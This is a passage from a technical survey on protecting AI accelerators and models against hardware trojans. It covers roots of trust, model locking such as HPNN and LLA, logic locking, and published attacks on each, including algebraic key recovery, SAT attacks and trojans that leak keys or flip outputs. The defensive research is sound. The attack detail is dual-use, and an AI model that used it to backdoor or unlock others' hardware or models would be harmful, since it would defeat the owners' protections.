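
The device recovers the fingerprint inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software cannot read or alter. If the fingerprint is wrong, the device stops the model. It checks the fingerprint when the model starts, at regular intervals, and whenever the operating system reports a change to the model's memory. On an Intel processor, the checks added 0.7% to the running time of the VGG-16 network and 1.9% to that of the smaller MobileNet. Running a whole network inside the trusted environment was about 12 times slower than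 running it without protection.

The fingerprint is a looser check than an authentication code. The marked layers held only 10% to 13% of each model, and changes to other layers don't affect the fingerprint. The designers shuffle the weights in memory so that large alterations are likely to hit some marked ones, but an attacker who flips a few well-chosen bits could easily miss them. Chen and colleagues tested the fingerprint by adding random noise to the marked weights, whereas a careful attacker would choose which weights to change. They acknowledge that an attacker who breaks the trusted environment could learn the fingerprint and forge it. A trojan that doesn't change the stored weights would not affect the fingerprint.

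### Which chips have a root of trust in 2026

OpenTitan is now in commercial use, as Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment* added that Google expected to install the chips in its data centres later in the year. This version of OpenTitan, made by Nuvoton, is a separate security chip that sits beside a computer's main processor and is not part of an AI accelerator.

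Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust inside a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, and Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presented it as a block for CPUs, GPUs and accelerators. Caliptra reuses some circuits from OpenTitan. CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, released version 2.1 of the circuit design in October 2025.

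It is harder to find out which products contain Caliptra. In December 2025, ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* found that no vendor had announced a specific product line. MacDonald and colleagues, writing in November 2026, count Caliptra among the open roots of trust already in production but do not name a chip. Someone buying an accelerator would have to ask the manufacturer whether it contains Caliptra.

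The best-documented accelerators with a root of trust use closed designs. *EnclaveX* (2026) lists NVIDIA's H100, H200 and newer Blackwell GPUs, and Graphcore's processors, as accelerators with trusted execution. NVIDIA's version, called confidential computing, protects a customer's model and data from the company that runs the server by encrypting and authenticating traffic between the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

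The protection can have little effect on speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads on one server with the protection on and off. Language models answered requests about 1% to 3% more slowly when the software was well configured, and 30% to 40% more slowly in some poor configurations. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. Nearly all the slowdown came from communication, and the GPUs' arithmetic ran at its usual speed. This fits the design, which protects the links around the processing elements without changing the elements themselves. The study did not test whether the protection works.

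Gu and colleagues examined the security of the H100 as far as NVIDIA's closed design allowed. With confidential computing on, a firewall hid almost all of the GPU's control registers from the server's operator, but 1,042 register fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of them do. The encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU also left some information about commands unencrypted. An attacker could alter part of it and perhaps make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

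The H100 decrypts the weights and checks them as they enter the GPU. Unlike GuardNN, it then keeps them unencrypted in its own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to reach that memory, and Lee and colleagues note that other GPU designs make the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker with a probe on the memory bus, but not for a trojan, which is already inside the package.

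### After the last check

GuardNN last checks a weight as it moves from off-chip memory to the on-chip buffer. Suppose the weight 2 passes this check, and a trojan in the processing element then computes 2 × 1 as −2. The neuron outputs zero. If the accelerator writes that zero to memory, it computes a valid authentication code for it, because the code only detects changes made after the write. The incorrect zero therefore passes the check when the next layer reads it. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built into a Xilinx accelerator works at a similar point, replacing weights as they enter the buffer.

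A trojan in the last layer can even change the answer from "dog" to "cat" before GuardNN signs it. The signed statement then contains the correct hashes of the image, the weights and the instructions, along with a hash of the wrong answer, and the customer's signature check passes. To discover the error, the customer would have to repeat the calculation elsewhere or demand a proof of correct computation, which is a different kind of defence.

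Attestation of the chip itself has the same limit. The records in an H100's report are hashes of firmware and settings, which a processor can read as data. The report contains no hash of the circuits because a processor cannot read its own gates. If a foundry adds a trojan without the manufacturer's knowledge, the manufacturer still installs a key and issues a certificate, so the chip is authentic even though it is compromised. Verifying a chip's circuits is harder than verifying its authenticity, and Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* that cloud providers must verify the authenticity of their hardware but cannot do so alone.

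A signature on a model has a similar weakness, because it only identifies who signed the file. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign a backdoored model. HAMLOCK's edited neurons would also pass the signature check if the edit was made before signing.

Authenticated memory should help against the trojan that Zhao and colleagues placed in the memory controller, if the chip encrypts its data before the controller receives it. The trojan could still replace activations with zeros, but the authentication check would fail when the next layer read them. Encryption alone would be weaker, since the zeros would decrypt to random-looking values that could ruin the result just as badly.

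A root of trust could also make some trojans harder to prepare. In Warnecke and colleagues' attack, the attacker has to extract the model from a device and later load new weights into the trojan. Encrypted storage and signed updates would obstruct both steps. These benefits follow from how the checks work, but none of the studies of roots of trust described here tested one against a trojan.

### Attacks on the root of trust

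For decades, engineers treated the chip as the one part of a system they could rely on. *FuCE* (2021) points out that hardware trojans undermined that assumption. The root of trust is itself a circuit, so an attacker can target it like any other.

Cisco's routers contained a "trust anchor", an FPGA-based module meant to ensure that the router started with genuine software. *Patching FPGAs* (Puschner, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Kataria and colleagues defeated this module by altering the FPGA's bitstream. The flaw became known as Thrangrycat. The attackers didn't have to understand the security circuit, because they changed only the settings of the FPGA's input and output pins. Even a module that checks software well can't protect the router if an attacker controls the module's pins.

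Thrangrycat was a change to a finished product, so it was not a hardware trojan in the strict sense. But Puschner and colleagues inserted full trojans into a version of OpenTitan that ran on an FPGA. One captured a secret encryption key as the chip loaded it. Another changed instructions on their way from the program memory to the processor, after the point where verified boot would have checked them. They recommend using an FPGA as a trust anchor only if its owner can reliably rule out changes to the bitstream. The OpenTitan chips in Chromebooks have fixed circuits, so an attacker cannot alter them this way. A dishonest foundry or compromised design tool could still add a similar circuit before the chip is made.

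Attackers can also bypass the root of trust without changing it. Researchers have recently extracted attestation keys from server processors, and anyone with such a key can sign false reports. NVIDIA's confidential computing also depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, which controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite more than ten studies of flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that protect these virtual machines. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can change the model before the GPU receives it.

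### Whether a small module is easier to trust

Supporters of roots of trust can reply that a small module is easier to audit than a whole accelerator, and that a more trusted company can make it separately. Their argument is stronger when the design is open. *SYNFI* (2022), a study of fault attacks on OpenTitan, notes that buyers of closed roots of trust have to trust the manufacturer, while anyone can inspect OpenTitan's design. Attackers can inspect it too, so its protections have to work even against people who know how they are built.

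MacDonald and colleagues tested the argument by building Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that looks for bugs in roots of trust and then tries to reproduce them. It scanned about 72,000 lines of code from three open projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. That count probably includes duplicates, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware. It also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with additional capabilities, such as physical access. Even so, Mjolnir found many mistakes in designs that security specialists had written and published for inspection.

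Five of the confirmed bugs were in the circuit design of OpenTitan's top level, which connects the chip's main blocks. Developers can patch most firmware after a product ships, but a flaw in the read-only boot program or the circuits stays in every chip already sold.

The results partly support the defenders. A small open module can now be audited cheaply, as the scan of OpenTitan's circuits cost about $146. But in a test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, Mjolnir's better run found 17. Those bugs were accidental, whereas a trojan's designer tries to make the malicious part look ordinary, so a clean audit would be weaker evidence against a trojan than against a bug. *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) evaluates a more direct way to look for trojans. It takes 108 checks that engineers had already written to verify OpenTitan's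 blocks and measures how much of each circuit they would cover as trojan detectors.

A root of trust may also be no simpler to read than an accelerator. An accelerator takes up a large area mainly because it repeats the same processing element many times, and an auditor has to read that element's design only once. Hua and colleagues started from an accelerator with about 9,000 lines of code, and GuardNN's protection and firmware added nearly 13,000, though line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable.

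An audit of the design also does not cover the manufactured chip, which a foundry may have altered. A small root of trust is easier to check for such changes because there is less silicon to photograph and compare with the layout. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes a project with Google and lowRISC to examine the hardware security of the actual chips. Such laboratory work can find weaknesses that a reader of the source code would miss, but it does not necessarily look for trojans.

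Making the root of trust separately removes a different risk. Some NVIDIA systems contain a security chip from another company, Microchip, and both this chip and the GPU's own boot program check the GPU's first piece of security firmware, so a trojan in only one of them could not get false firmware accepted. The Microchip chip checks firmware as the GPU starts up, but it does not check the sums that the GPU's processing elements produce afterwards.

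## Locking neurons with a key held on the chip

The checks in the previous section stop before the network's computation begins. Model locking uses a secret key in the computation itself. The model's owner prepares it so that it works properly only on a chip that holds the right key. If someone copies the weights onto a chip without that key, the network makes mistakes.

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) introduced the best-known scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. They built it to prevent model theft. A company could publish its weights on a public website and still charge for their use, because only customers with its chips would get correct answers. Such a lock might also hinder some hardware trojans, but that is an inference from how it works. None of the model-lock studies described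 here tested a lock against a trojan.

### How HPNN locks a neuron

The owner first picks some neurons in the network's hidden layers and gives each a secret bit K, which is 0 or 1. Together these bits form the key. A locked neuron then computes its pre-activation as

z = (−1)<sup>K</sup> (w·x + b)

If K is 0, this is the ordinary formula. If K is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the sum before it applies ReLU.

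The example neuron from the first section has weights 0.5, −1 and 2 and a bias of −0.5. With inputs 2, 1 and 1.4, its sum is 1 − 1 + 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3. Suppose its correct key bit is 0. On a customer's chip, ReLU leaves 2.3 unchanged, but on a chip with the wrong bit the sum becomes −2.3, which ReLU turns into 0. If the inputs instead give a sum of −2.3, the neuron should output 0, but with the wrong bit it outputs 2.3.

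The owner trains the network with the key already in place. Training repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error, and for a locked neuron that direction depends on K:

∂z/∂w = (−1)<sup>K</sup> x

When K is 1, each weight update has the opposite sign, so the neuron learns weights that are useful only after the chip reverses the sign of the sum. The key stays fixed during training. Afterwards, the owner publishes the weights and installs the key in the chips it sells, usually in tamper-proof memory or a root of trust.

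The accelerator applies the key after it has finished a neuron's running total and before the ReLU circuit reads it. For a floating-point number, this takes a single exclusive-or gate on the sign bit S:

S* = S ⊕ K

The small trojan in the first section used the same gate, with its trigger signal in place of the key bit.

### Accuracy without the key

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how accurate the published weights would be for an unauthorised user. Accuracy fell by between 73.22 and 80.17 percentage points across several networks and datasets. On a task with ten classes, a fall of 80 points would take a network from 90% accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing.

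A thief can try to repair a locked network by fine-tuning it, which means training the stolen weights a little further on whatever data the thief has. Chakraborty and colleagues report that HPNN withstands this attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), describe HPNN's finding as being that training from the locked weights with a wrong key takes even more computing than training a new network from scratch.

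Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* that giving each HPNN customer a different key means retraining every model for every key. The owner could probably avoid this retraining by negating a trained neuron's weights and bias and setting K to 1, since the two changes of sign cancel and the neuron behaves as before. Goldstein and colleagues also ran HPNN on a small network for handwritten digits and found that a wrong key strongly distorted how often the network gave each answer. A thief who noticed the distortion could tell that the model was locked.

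### Other model locks

*Deep-Lock* (2020) encrypts every weight using substitution tables, a standard component of ciphers. The chip must then decrypt each weight before using it, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that decrypting a model as it runs adds significant overhead.

In their own scheme, Goldstein and colleagues leave the weights readable but put them in the wrong places. A convolutional layer contains filters, small grids of weights that each look for one pattern. The owner swaps pairs of filters, or rows and columns within them, according to the bits of a key, and the chip swaps them back as it loads them. The scheme requires no retraining. In tests on ImageNet, a 32-bit key that swapped whole filters reduced accuracy by 16.96% for ResNet-18 and 61.64% for ResNet-50. Swapping rows or columns had almost no effect with keys of up to 64 bits. They present small losses as a "stealth"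 option, in which a thief might use the damaged model without realising that it is locked. They describe the circuit only in outline, because chip companies have not published the details of their weight loaders.

Other schemes tie a model to one chip. No two chips are exactly alike, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns their tiny manufacturing differences into a number. The device sends the PUF an input called a challenge, and the PUF returns a response that another chip would not reproduce. That response can serve as a key that does not have to be stored.

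*RBNN* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combines a PUF with a key for each user. The PUF is the pattern of zeros and ones that appears in a chip's memory when it powers on. The PUF key and the user's key together set the order of the weights in a binary network, whose weights are all +1 or −1. The researchers trained a single set of weights to perform up to seven tasks, each with its own ordering, and lost at most about 1% accuracy on each. A customer who pays for one task gets only the key to that ordering.

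Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) encrypt only some of the weights. Their paper, *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, went online in March 2026, but they first published it in 2024. For each chosen weight w, they pick a random challenge c and store

p = w ⊕ f(c)

where f(c) is the chip's response. The right chip recovers w by computing p ⊕ f(c), whereas a cloned machine gets a different response and a useless weight. In tests on four small networks for images, speech and text, encrypting 5% of one layer's weights already reduced accuracy significantly, and about 20% was enough for copy protection. The researchers simulated the PUF in software and did not measure speed. They considered only a thief who copies the stored model and explicitly left out supply-chain attacks, the category that includes hardware trojans. Their research centre, SCCH (2024),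 also names fine-tuning as a major threat to partly encrypted models.

Locks also differ in how many devices they cover. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes locks for a family of devices, a single product or an individual machine. *EdgePro Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2024) uses "passwords" for chosen neurons, and the model does not work properly without them.

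| Lock | What the key controls | Source of the key | Where the correct values reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | The signs of chosen neurons' sums | Stored on the chip | Just before ReLU |
| *Deep-Lock* | Every weight | A secret key | Wherever the chip decrypts the weights |
| Goldstein and colleagues | The order of filters, rows or columns | Loaded once into a register on the chip | In the weight loader, before the processing elements |
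| Qiu and colleagues | The order of the weights in each layer | The user's key and the chip's memory pattern | When the device sets up the network for a task |
| Dorfmeister and colleagues | Some of the weights in one layer | The chip's PUF | In main memory, when the model loads |

An authorised chip has to recover the correct values somewhere in its circuitry for the model to work. A trojan downstream of that point can use them as freely as the rest of the chip does.

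### What a lock might do against a trojan

The argument for locks as a defence is that some attackers need detailed knowledge of the network. Clements and Lao's attacker, for example, has to calculate a network's internal values from its weights to choose which neurons to alter and to set the trigger.

If this attacker has a locked model's published weights but not its key, their simulation might give 0 for the example neuron while the real chip computes 2.3. A trigger set to fire at 0 would then never fire. Even if it did, a change meant to raise the "cat" score might have no effect or raise the "truck" score instead, because the neurons in later layers would also differ from the simulation. With 100 locked neurons there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible keys, too many for the attacker to prepare for them all.

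Locking the neurons would hinder Warnecke and colleagues' attack in the same way, because its replacement weights have to suit the activations that reach the last layer. An attacker with the wrong key would calculate the wrong activations and choose the wrong weights.

Several other trojans work without such planning. Zhao and colleagues' memory trojan writes zeros, its targeted version alters the input image, and *FINN-Tro* can swap two of the final scores. HPNN locks only hidden neurons, so HAMLOCK's payload can still raise a logit whatever the key is. A lock might interfere with HAMLOCK's trigger if the attacker edited a locked neuron, because the wrong sign would turn a very high activation into zero. But a supplier who builds the chip could probably see which neurons have a flipping circuit and edit a different one.

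Even a trojan that depends on exact values can read them on the chip. After the flipping circuit applies the key, the neuron's true output of 2.3 goes to the buffer and then to the next layer, and a trojan on that path can read or replace it. A trojan could also copy the key bits from the wires that feed the flipping circuits, much as one of Puschner and colleagues' trojans captured a key in OpenTitan. The lock therefore hides the true values from someone working with a copy of the model, but not from a circuit inside the authorised chip.

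Whether a lock that scrambles weights can disrupt a trojan depends on the order of the circuits. If a trojan that replaces weights at certain memory addresses sits before Goldstein and colleagues' weight loader, the loader would move some of the attacker's values to the wrong places. Warnecke and colleagues proposed a similar shuffle as a countermeasure to their own attack. If the trojan sits after the loader, the weights reach it in their proper places. The scheme by Dorfmeister and colleagues decrypts the whole model into main memory when the model loads, so the correct weights then travel to the accelerator without protection from the lock.

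HPNN could save an attacker some work. Warnecke and colleagues assumed that someone would have to extract the model from a device before arming their trojan, but HPNN's owner publishes the weights, so an attacker would only need to find the key.

### Why ReLU exposes a key bit

Li and colleagues showed how an attacker can recover an HPNN key without being able to read it from the chip's memory. The attacker has the published weights and a working chip, can run chosen inputs on it, and sees the logits or class probabilities. The attacker needs no training data, whereas HPNN's designers had assumed an attacker with some.

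The method relies on ReLU letting positive sums through and blocking negative ones. Reversing the sign of the sum changes which side gets through but leaves the boundary at zero. An attacker can therefore use the published weights to find an input at which the sum is zero, without knowing K. Moving the input slightly to either side of that point then reveals K.

For the example neuron, inputs of 1, 2 and 1 give 0.5 − 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 0. The attacker varies the third input a little:

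| Third input | w·x + b | Output if K = 0 | Output if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the output changes when the sum rises, K is 0. If it changes when the sum falls, K is 1.

In a real network the attacker sees only the final scores, not the output of a hidden neuron, but a change in one neuron nearly always reaches the scores through some chain of active neurons. To find a point where the neuron's sum is zero, the attacker picks a random line through the input space, looks for two points on it where the sum has opposite signs, and repeatedly halves the gap between them.

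It is harder to change one neuron's sum without disturbing its neighbours in the same layer. Close to a given input, all the layers up to the target act together as one linear function, so the attacker can look for a suitable nudge v by solving

A v = e

Here A is the combined weight matrix of those layers, and e is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the target neuron's place. The attacker works through the network layer by layer, because a neuron's zero point depends on the key bits in earlier layers but not on those in its own. Working in this order takes little computation, since the attacker never has to guess the whole key at once.

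The equation may have no solution if the target layer is wider than an earlier one, since a few inputs cannot control many neurons independently. Where it has none, Li and colleagues replace each neuron's unknown sign with a number between −1 and 1. They adjust these numbers, keeping the weights fixed, until their copy of the network gives the same outputs as the chip. They then round each number to −1 or 1 to guess the key bit.

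The attacker checks the guessed key bits against the next layer. The network's response has a kink at a neuron's zero point, where ReLU switches on or off. If all the bits guessed so far are right, the chip has a kink at the same input as the copy. If the kinks don't match, at least one bit is wrong, and the attacker flips the least certain bits until the kinks match.

### Key recovery in practice

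Li and colleagues tested the attack on four kinds of network: a small fully connected network (MLP), a small image network (LeNet), the 18-layer version of ResNet, and a vision transformer with 12 blocks. MLP and LeNet classified MNIST digits, and the other two classified CIFAR-10 photographs. In the table, a query is one run of an input on the working chip, and the accuracy with a wrong key is an average over 16 random keys.

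| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with a wrong key | Queries to recover the key | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 156 | 0.18 |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 1,166 | 6.48 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10.02 |
| ResNet | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 17,296 | 256 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 1,247 |
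| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 12,864 | 954 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 6,705 |

The attack recovered every key bit in every test, and the slowest run took less than two hours on a workstation with one graphics card. Longer keys gave little extra protection. On the MLP, each additional bit required only three more queries, whereas it would double the work of trying every key. The full method was necessary for large networks. When Li and colleagues used only the step that adjusts unknown signs, they recovered 56.6% of the ResNet's 196 bits, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

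They argue that small changes to HPNN would not stop the attack. If an owner multiplied the sum by a number other than −1, altered a single weight, or put key bits in convolutional layers, the attacker could reduce the problem to the one already solved or to an easier one.

Since HPNN publishes one set of weights for everyone, all authorised chips need the same key, and recovering it from one chip exposes them all. The attack needs a working chip, so a foundry could not use it in time to design a trojan for the first batch, but could for a later one. A programmable trojan like the one by Warnecke and colleagues avoids this limit, because the attacker chooses the replacement weights after the product is on sale.

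### Wrong keys that barely matter

With a random wrong key of 196 bits, the ResNet was still 94.9% accurate, compared with 95.2% with the right key, so a thief could ignore the lock. This 0.3-point drop looks inconsistent with the losses of more than 73 points that Chakraborty and colleagues reported.

The most likely explanation is the share of neurons that the key controls. Li and colleagues' MLP has 256 neurons in its first hidden layer and 64 in its second. They spread the key evenly over the layers, so 128 bits locked 40% of the hidden neurons, including every neuron in the second layer. Accuracy fell to 7.5%, which is worse than guessing. A 32-bit key locked only 10% of the neurons, and accuracy fell to 27.6%. The ResNet computes at least tens of thousands of hidden values for each image, so 196 locked neurons are well under 1% of the total. A random key also gets about half its bits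 right by chance, so only about 98 of those neurons had the wrong sign.

The network's structure may also matter. ResNets and transformers have shortcuts that carry values around a layer, so some information probably bypasses the locked neurons. HPNN therefore shows that locking can cause large accuracy losses when the key covers enough of a network, but this result doesn't apply to a short key on a large network.

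This weakens the case for HPNN as an obstacle to trojans. If a simulation with the wrong key still gives nearly all the right answers, most of its internal values are probably close to the real ones. A trojan's designer could then base the trojan on neurons the key hardly affects. The owner could lock many more neurons, but anyone with a working chip could still recover the longer key.

### Repairs since 2024

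Some newer locks rearrange values instead of reversing their signs. Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* that rearrangement alone is not enough. They attacked a scheme by Rajendran and colleagues for a binary network that classifies handwritten digits. The network's first three layers each have 512 columns of weights, and a 256-bit key from the chip's PUF determines which neighbouring columns to swap. If each layer had an independent key, a thief using brute force would have 2<sup>768</sup> combinations to try.

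Basak and colleagues started with a key of all zeros. They tried each bit as 0 and as 1 and kept whichever value made the network more accurate. This recovered about 85% of the key in seven minutes and raised accuracy from 58% to 93.5%, compared with 96.45% for the original network. Testing eight bits at a time recovered 87% but took about an hour. For simplicity, the researchers used one key for all three layers. The attacker needs the scrambled weights and 5,000 labelled images but never has to run the authorised chip. A network trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images reached only 59%, so the stolen weights helped the attacker considerably in this case.

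The attack works because each correct bit improves the network a little, so the attacker can tell whether a guess was right. It also shows that an attacker may not need the exact key. Having 85% of the bits would be less useful to a trojan designer who needs precise internal values than to a thief, who only needs a working model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this kind of feedback in *LLA*, a lock for large language models. These models consist of many similar blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward part, where one layer expands a list of values and the next shrinks it again. A few of the values are much larger than the rest and have an outsized effect on the model's output. LLA selects the neurons that contribute most to these outliers and shuffles their activations in small groups. The next layer's weights are stored in a matching order, so the shuffle cancels out only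 if the chip has the right key:

(a R Π)(Π<sup>T</sup> R<sup>T</sup> W) = a W

Here a is the list of activations, W is the next layer's original weight matrix, and Π is the shuffle that the key sets. R is a fixed mixing step that spreads the large values evenly over the protected neurons. Without it, an attacker could look for the few neurons that matter most, put those in order and ignore the others. The model's owner publishes only the combined matrix Π<sup>T</sup>R<sup>T</sup>W. On the chip, a small network of switches at the output of the processing elements performs the shuffle. Each switch passes two values straight through or swaps them, depending on a key bit.

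The researchers tested LLA on four language models with about 4 or 8 billion parameters. HPNN's sign flips only slightly reduced the models' performance in most settings, which fits the earlier ResNet result. LLA made the models unusable in every setting, and a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. The researchers then gave an attacker access to a working model and up to two hours per attempt. The best attempts restored at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original positions when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. When the researchers put sign flips in the same place, the attacker recovered one model's entire key in several settings.

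These results come from LLA's own designers, who did not test it against their 2024 algebraic attack. They argue that the attack would fail because all the key bits are in one layer that is wider than its input, and because the mixing step makes the bits depend on one another. They acknowledge that LLA works less well on very small language models, which lack prominent outliers. An attacker with enough computing power could also train a replacement that imitates the whole protected block.

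LLA might make a trojan harder to plan than HPNN does. It locks the first or second block, and a wrong key there disrupts nearly everything that follows, so an attacker without the key would know little about the later values. But once an authorised chip has applied the shuffle, the later blocks receive correct values, and a trojan in those blocks or at the final scores can still alter them.

In 2024, Li and colleagues recommended moving the key bits into the accelerator's arithmetic circuits, where each bit could affect many more values. However, *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* showed that locks in the circuits can let an attacker choose a wrong key that makes the accelerator behave as if it had a trojan.

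## Locking the accelerator's circuits and the danger of chosen wrong keys

A model lock such as HPNN protects the weights but leaves the accelerator's design open to anyone who handles it. Logic locking, the older technique that model locks developed from, hides part of the circuit. Before sending the design to outside companies, its owner adds key gates, extra gates with inputs for a secret key. The circuit works correctly only with the right key, and the foundry makes the chip without receiving that key.

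*Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes how chips are usually locked. Software turns the owner's design into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. The owner adds the key gates to the netlist and normally runs the software again to blend them into the surrounding logic. An outside company often draws the layout, and a foundry makes the chips. The finished chips go back to the owner, who activates each one by storing the key in it.

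### A lock on one gate

Suppose a small part of the circuit has two input wires, a and b, and its output y should be 1 only when both are 1. The owner adds an exclusive-or (XOR) gate with a key bit K:

y = (a AND b) ⊕ K

| a | b | y if K = 0 | y if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correct key bit is K = 0, and with K = 1 every output is wrong. The foundry sees the gates but not K, so it can't tell from the netlist alone which column the owner wants.

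The foundry could guess the key if an XOR gate always meant a key bit of 0 and its opposite, XNOR, always meant a key bit of 1. Reimann, Madhukumar Variyar and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Lock*, explain that owners can add inverters to hide this link. The foundry then has to work out whether each inverter belongs to the original circuit or to the lock.

Attackers can still use machine learning to make educated guesses about the key from the pattern of gates, as Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*. Some locks therefore use multiplexers, which connect either the real wire or a decoy depending on the key bit. Others hide whole operations, so that a key bit decides whether a circuit adds or subtracts two numbers.

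### Why a lock might keep trojans out

*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) lists trojans among the threats that logic locking is meant to counter, along with piracy and the sale of surplus chips. The argument is that a foundry must understand a circuit to add a targeted trojan, and locking makes the circuit harder to understand.

The lock can mislead the foundry about which signals are rare enough for a trigger. A wire that is 1 only when ten other wires are all 1 looks suitable, since this happens for about one in 1,024 random inputs. But if a key gate on that wire has a key bit of 1, it inverts the signal in the activated chip. The wire is then 1 for about 1,023 of every 1,024 inputs, and a trojan triggered by a 1 would fire almost immediately.

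The payload is also harder to plan. In the one-gate example, forcing y to 1 changes three of the four outputs if K is 0, but only one if K is 1.

At least one commercial chip relies on this argument. The MiG-V, a German processor for high-security uses, is the first commercially available one to combine logic locking with the open RISC-V instruction set. Its designers spread a 1,024-bit key over eleven critical modules, including the arithmetic unit and the instruction decoders, because they reasoned that a serious trojan would need to interact intelligently with such modules.

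However, the argument covers only trojans that depend on the locked logic. The 2021 survey notes that trojans that work regardless of the circuit's function remain possible. For example, locking the multipliers would not affect Zhao and colleagues' memory trojan. An accelerator's function is also hard to hide, because a foundry that sees thousands of identical blocks, each with two inputs and a running total, can probably guess that they multiply and add.

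The foundry can also attack the lock with a trojan. *TAAL* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2019) describes trojans whose triggers come from wires that the key doesn't affect, so the foundry can predict when they will fire. In the simplest design, the payload is a set of multiplexers that connects the stored key to the chip's output pins. The foundry inserts this trojan, obtains a chip after the owner has activated it, and triggers the trojan. As with HPNN, one leaked key unlocks every chip of the same design. The foundry would then know the circuit's true function and could design a more precise trojan for the next batch.

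Tamper-proof memory does not prevent this attack, because the key has to leave the memory to reach the key gates. The lock also cannot hide the circuit that loads the key because, as Reimann and colleagues explain, that circuit must work before the chip has its key.

### How a solver finds the key

An attacker may not need a trojan to get the key. They could use the SAT attack, which requires the locked netlist and a working chip. The attack is named after Boolean satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true.

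Adding a second key gate to the earlier circuit gives a small example:

y = ((a ⊕ K₁) AND b) ⊕ K₂

There are four possible keys, and the right one is 00.

| Key (K₁K₂) | y for a = 1, b = 1 | y for a = 0, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

The solver finds an input, a = 1, b = 1, for which two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker tries this input on the working chip, which outputs 1, so keys 01 and 10 are wrong. The two remaining keys give different outputs for a = 0, b = 0. The chip outputs 0, which rules out 11.

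The same loop works on large circuits. In each round, the solver finds an input for which two keys, both consistent with all the chip's outputs so far, would give different results. The chip's output for that input often eliminates many keys at once. When no such input exists, all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically, and the attacker can use any of them.

*Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) tested the attack on six published locking schemes. All six were vulnerable, and the attack unlocked 418 of 441 circuits.

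The attacker usually has to read and set values inside the chip, and can do so through scan chains, the wiring engineers use to test its internal registers. Some locks block this access after activation. Like the attack on HPNN's key, the SAT attack cannot start until the first batch of working chips is available. El Massad, Zhang and Garg (2017), in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication*, removed that delay with an attack that needs only the locked design. They demonstrated it on eight large circuits with two locking schemes.

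### Locks that corrupt few inputs

Designers responded with locks that limit how many wrong keys the solver can eliminate with each query to the working chip. In a scheme called SARLock, each wrong key gives the wrong output for only one input pattern, and that pattern is different for every wrong key, so each query eliminates only one wrong key. With a 32-bit key, the attacker might need about 4.3 billion queries.

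The drawback is that a chip with a wrong key works almost perfectly. With a k-bit key, SARLock and the related Anti-SAT corrupt the output for only about one input in 2<sup>k</sup>. *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption* (Zhou, Rezaei and Shen, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between how many queries an attacker must make and how many errors a wrong key causes. It adds that the locks designed after the SAT attack are vulnerable to structural analysis, in which the attacker studies how the added gates fit into the circuit. Jain and colleagues cite attacks that remove or bypass the locking block in SARLock and Anti-SAT.

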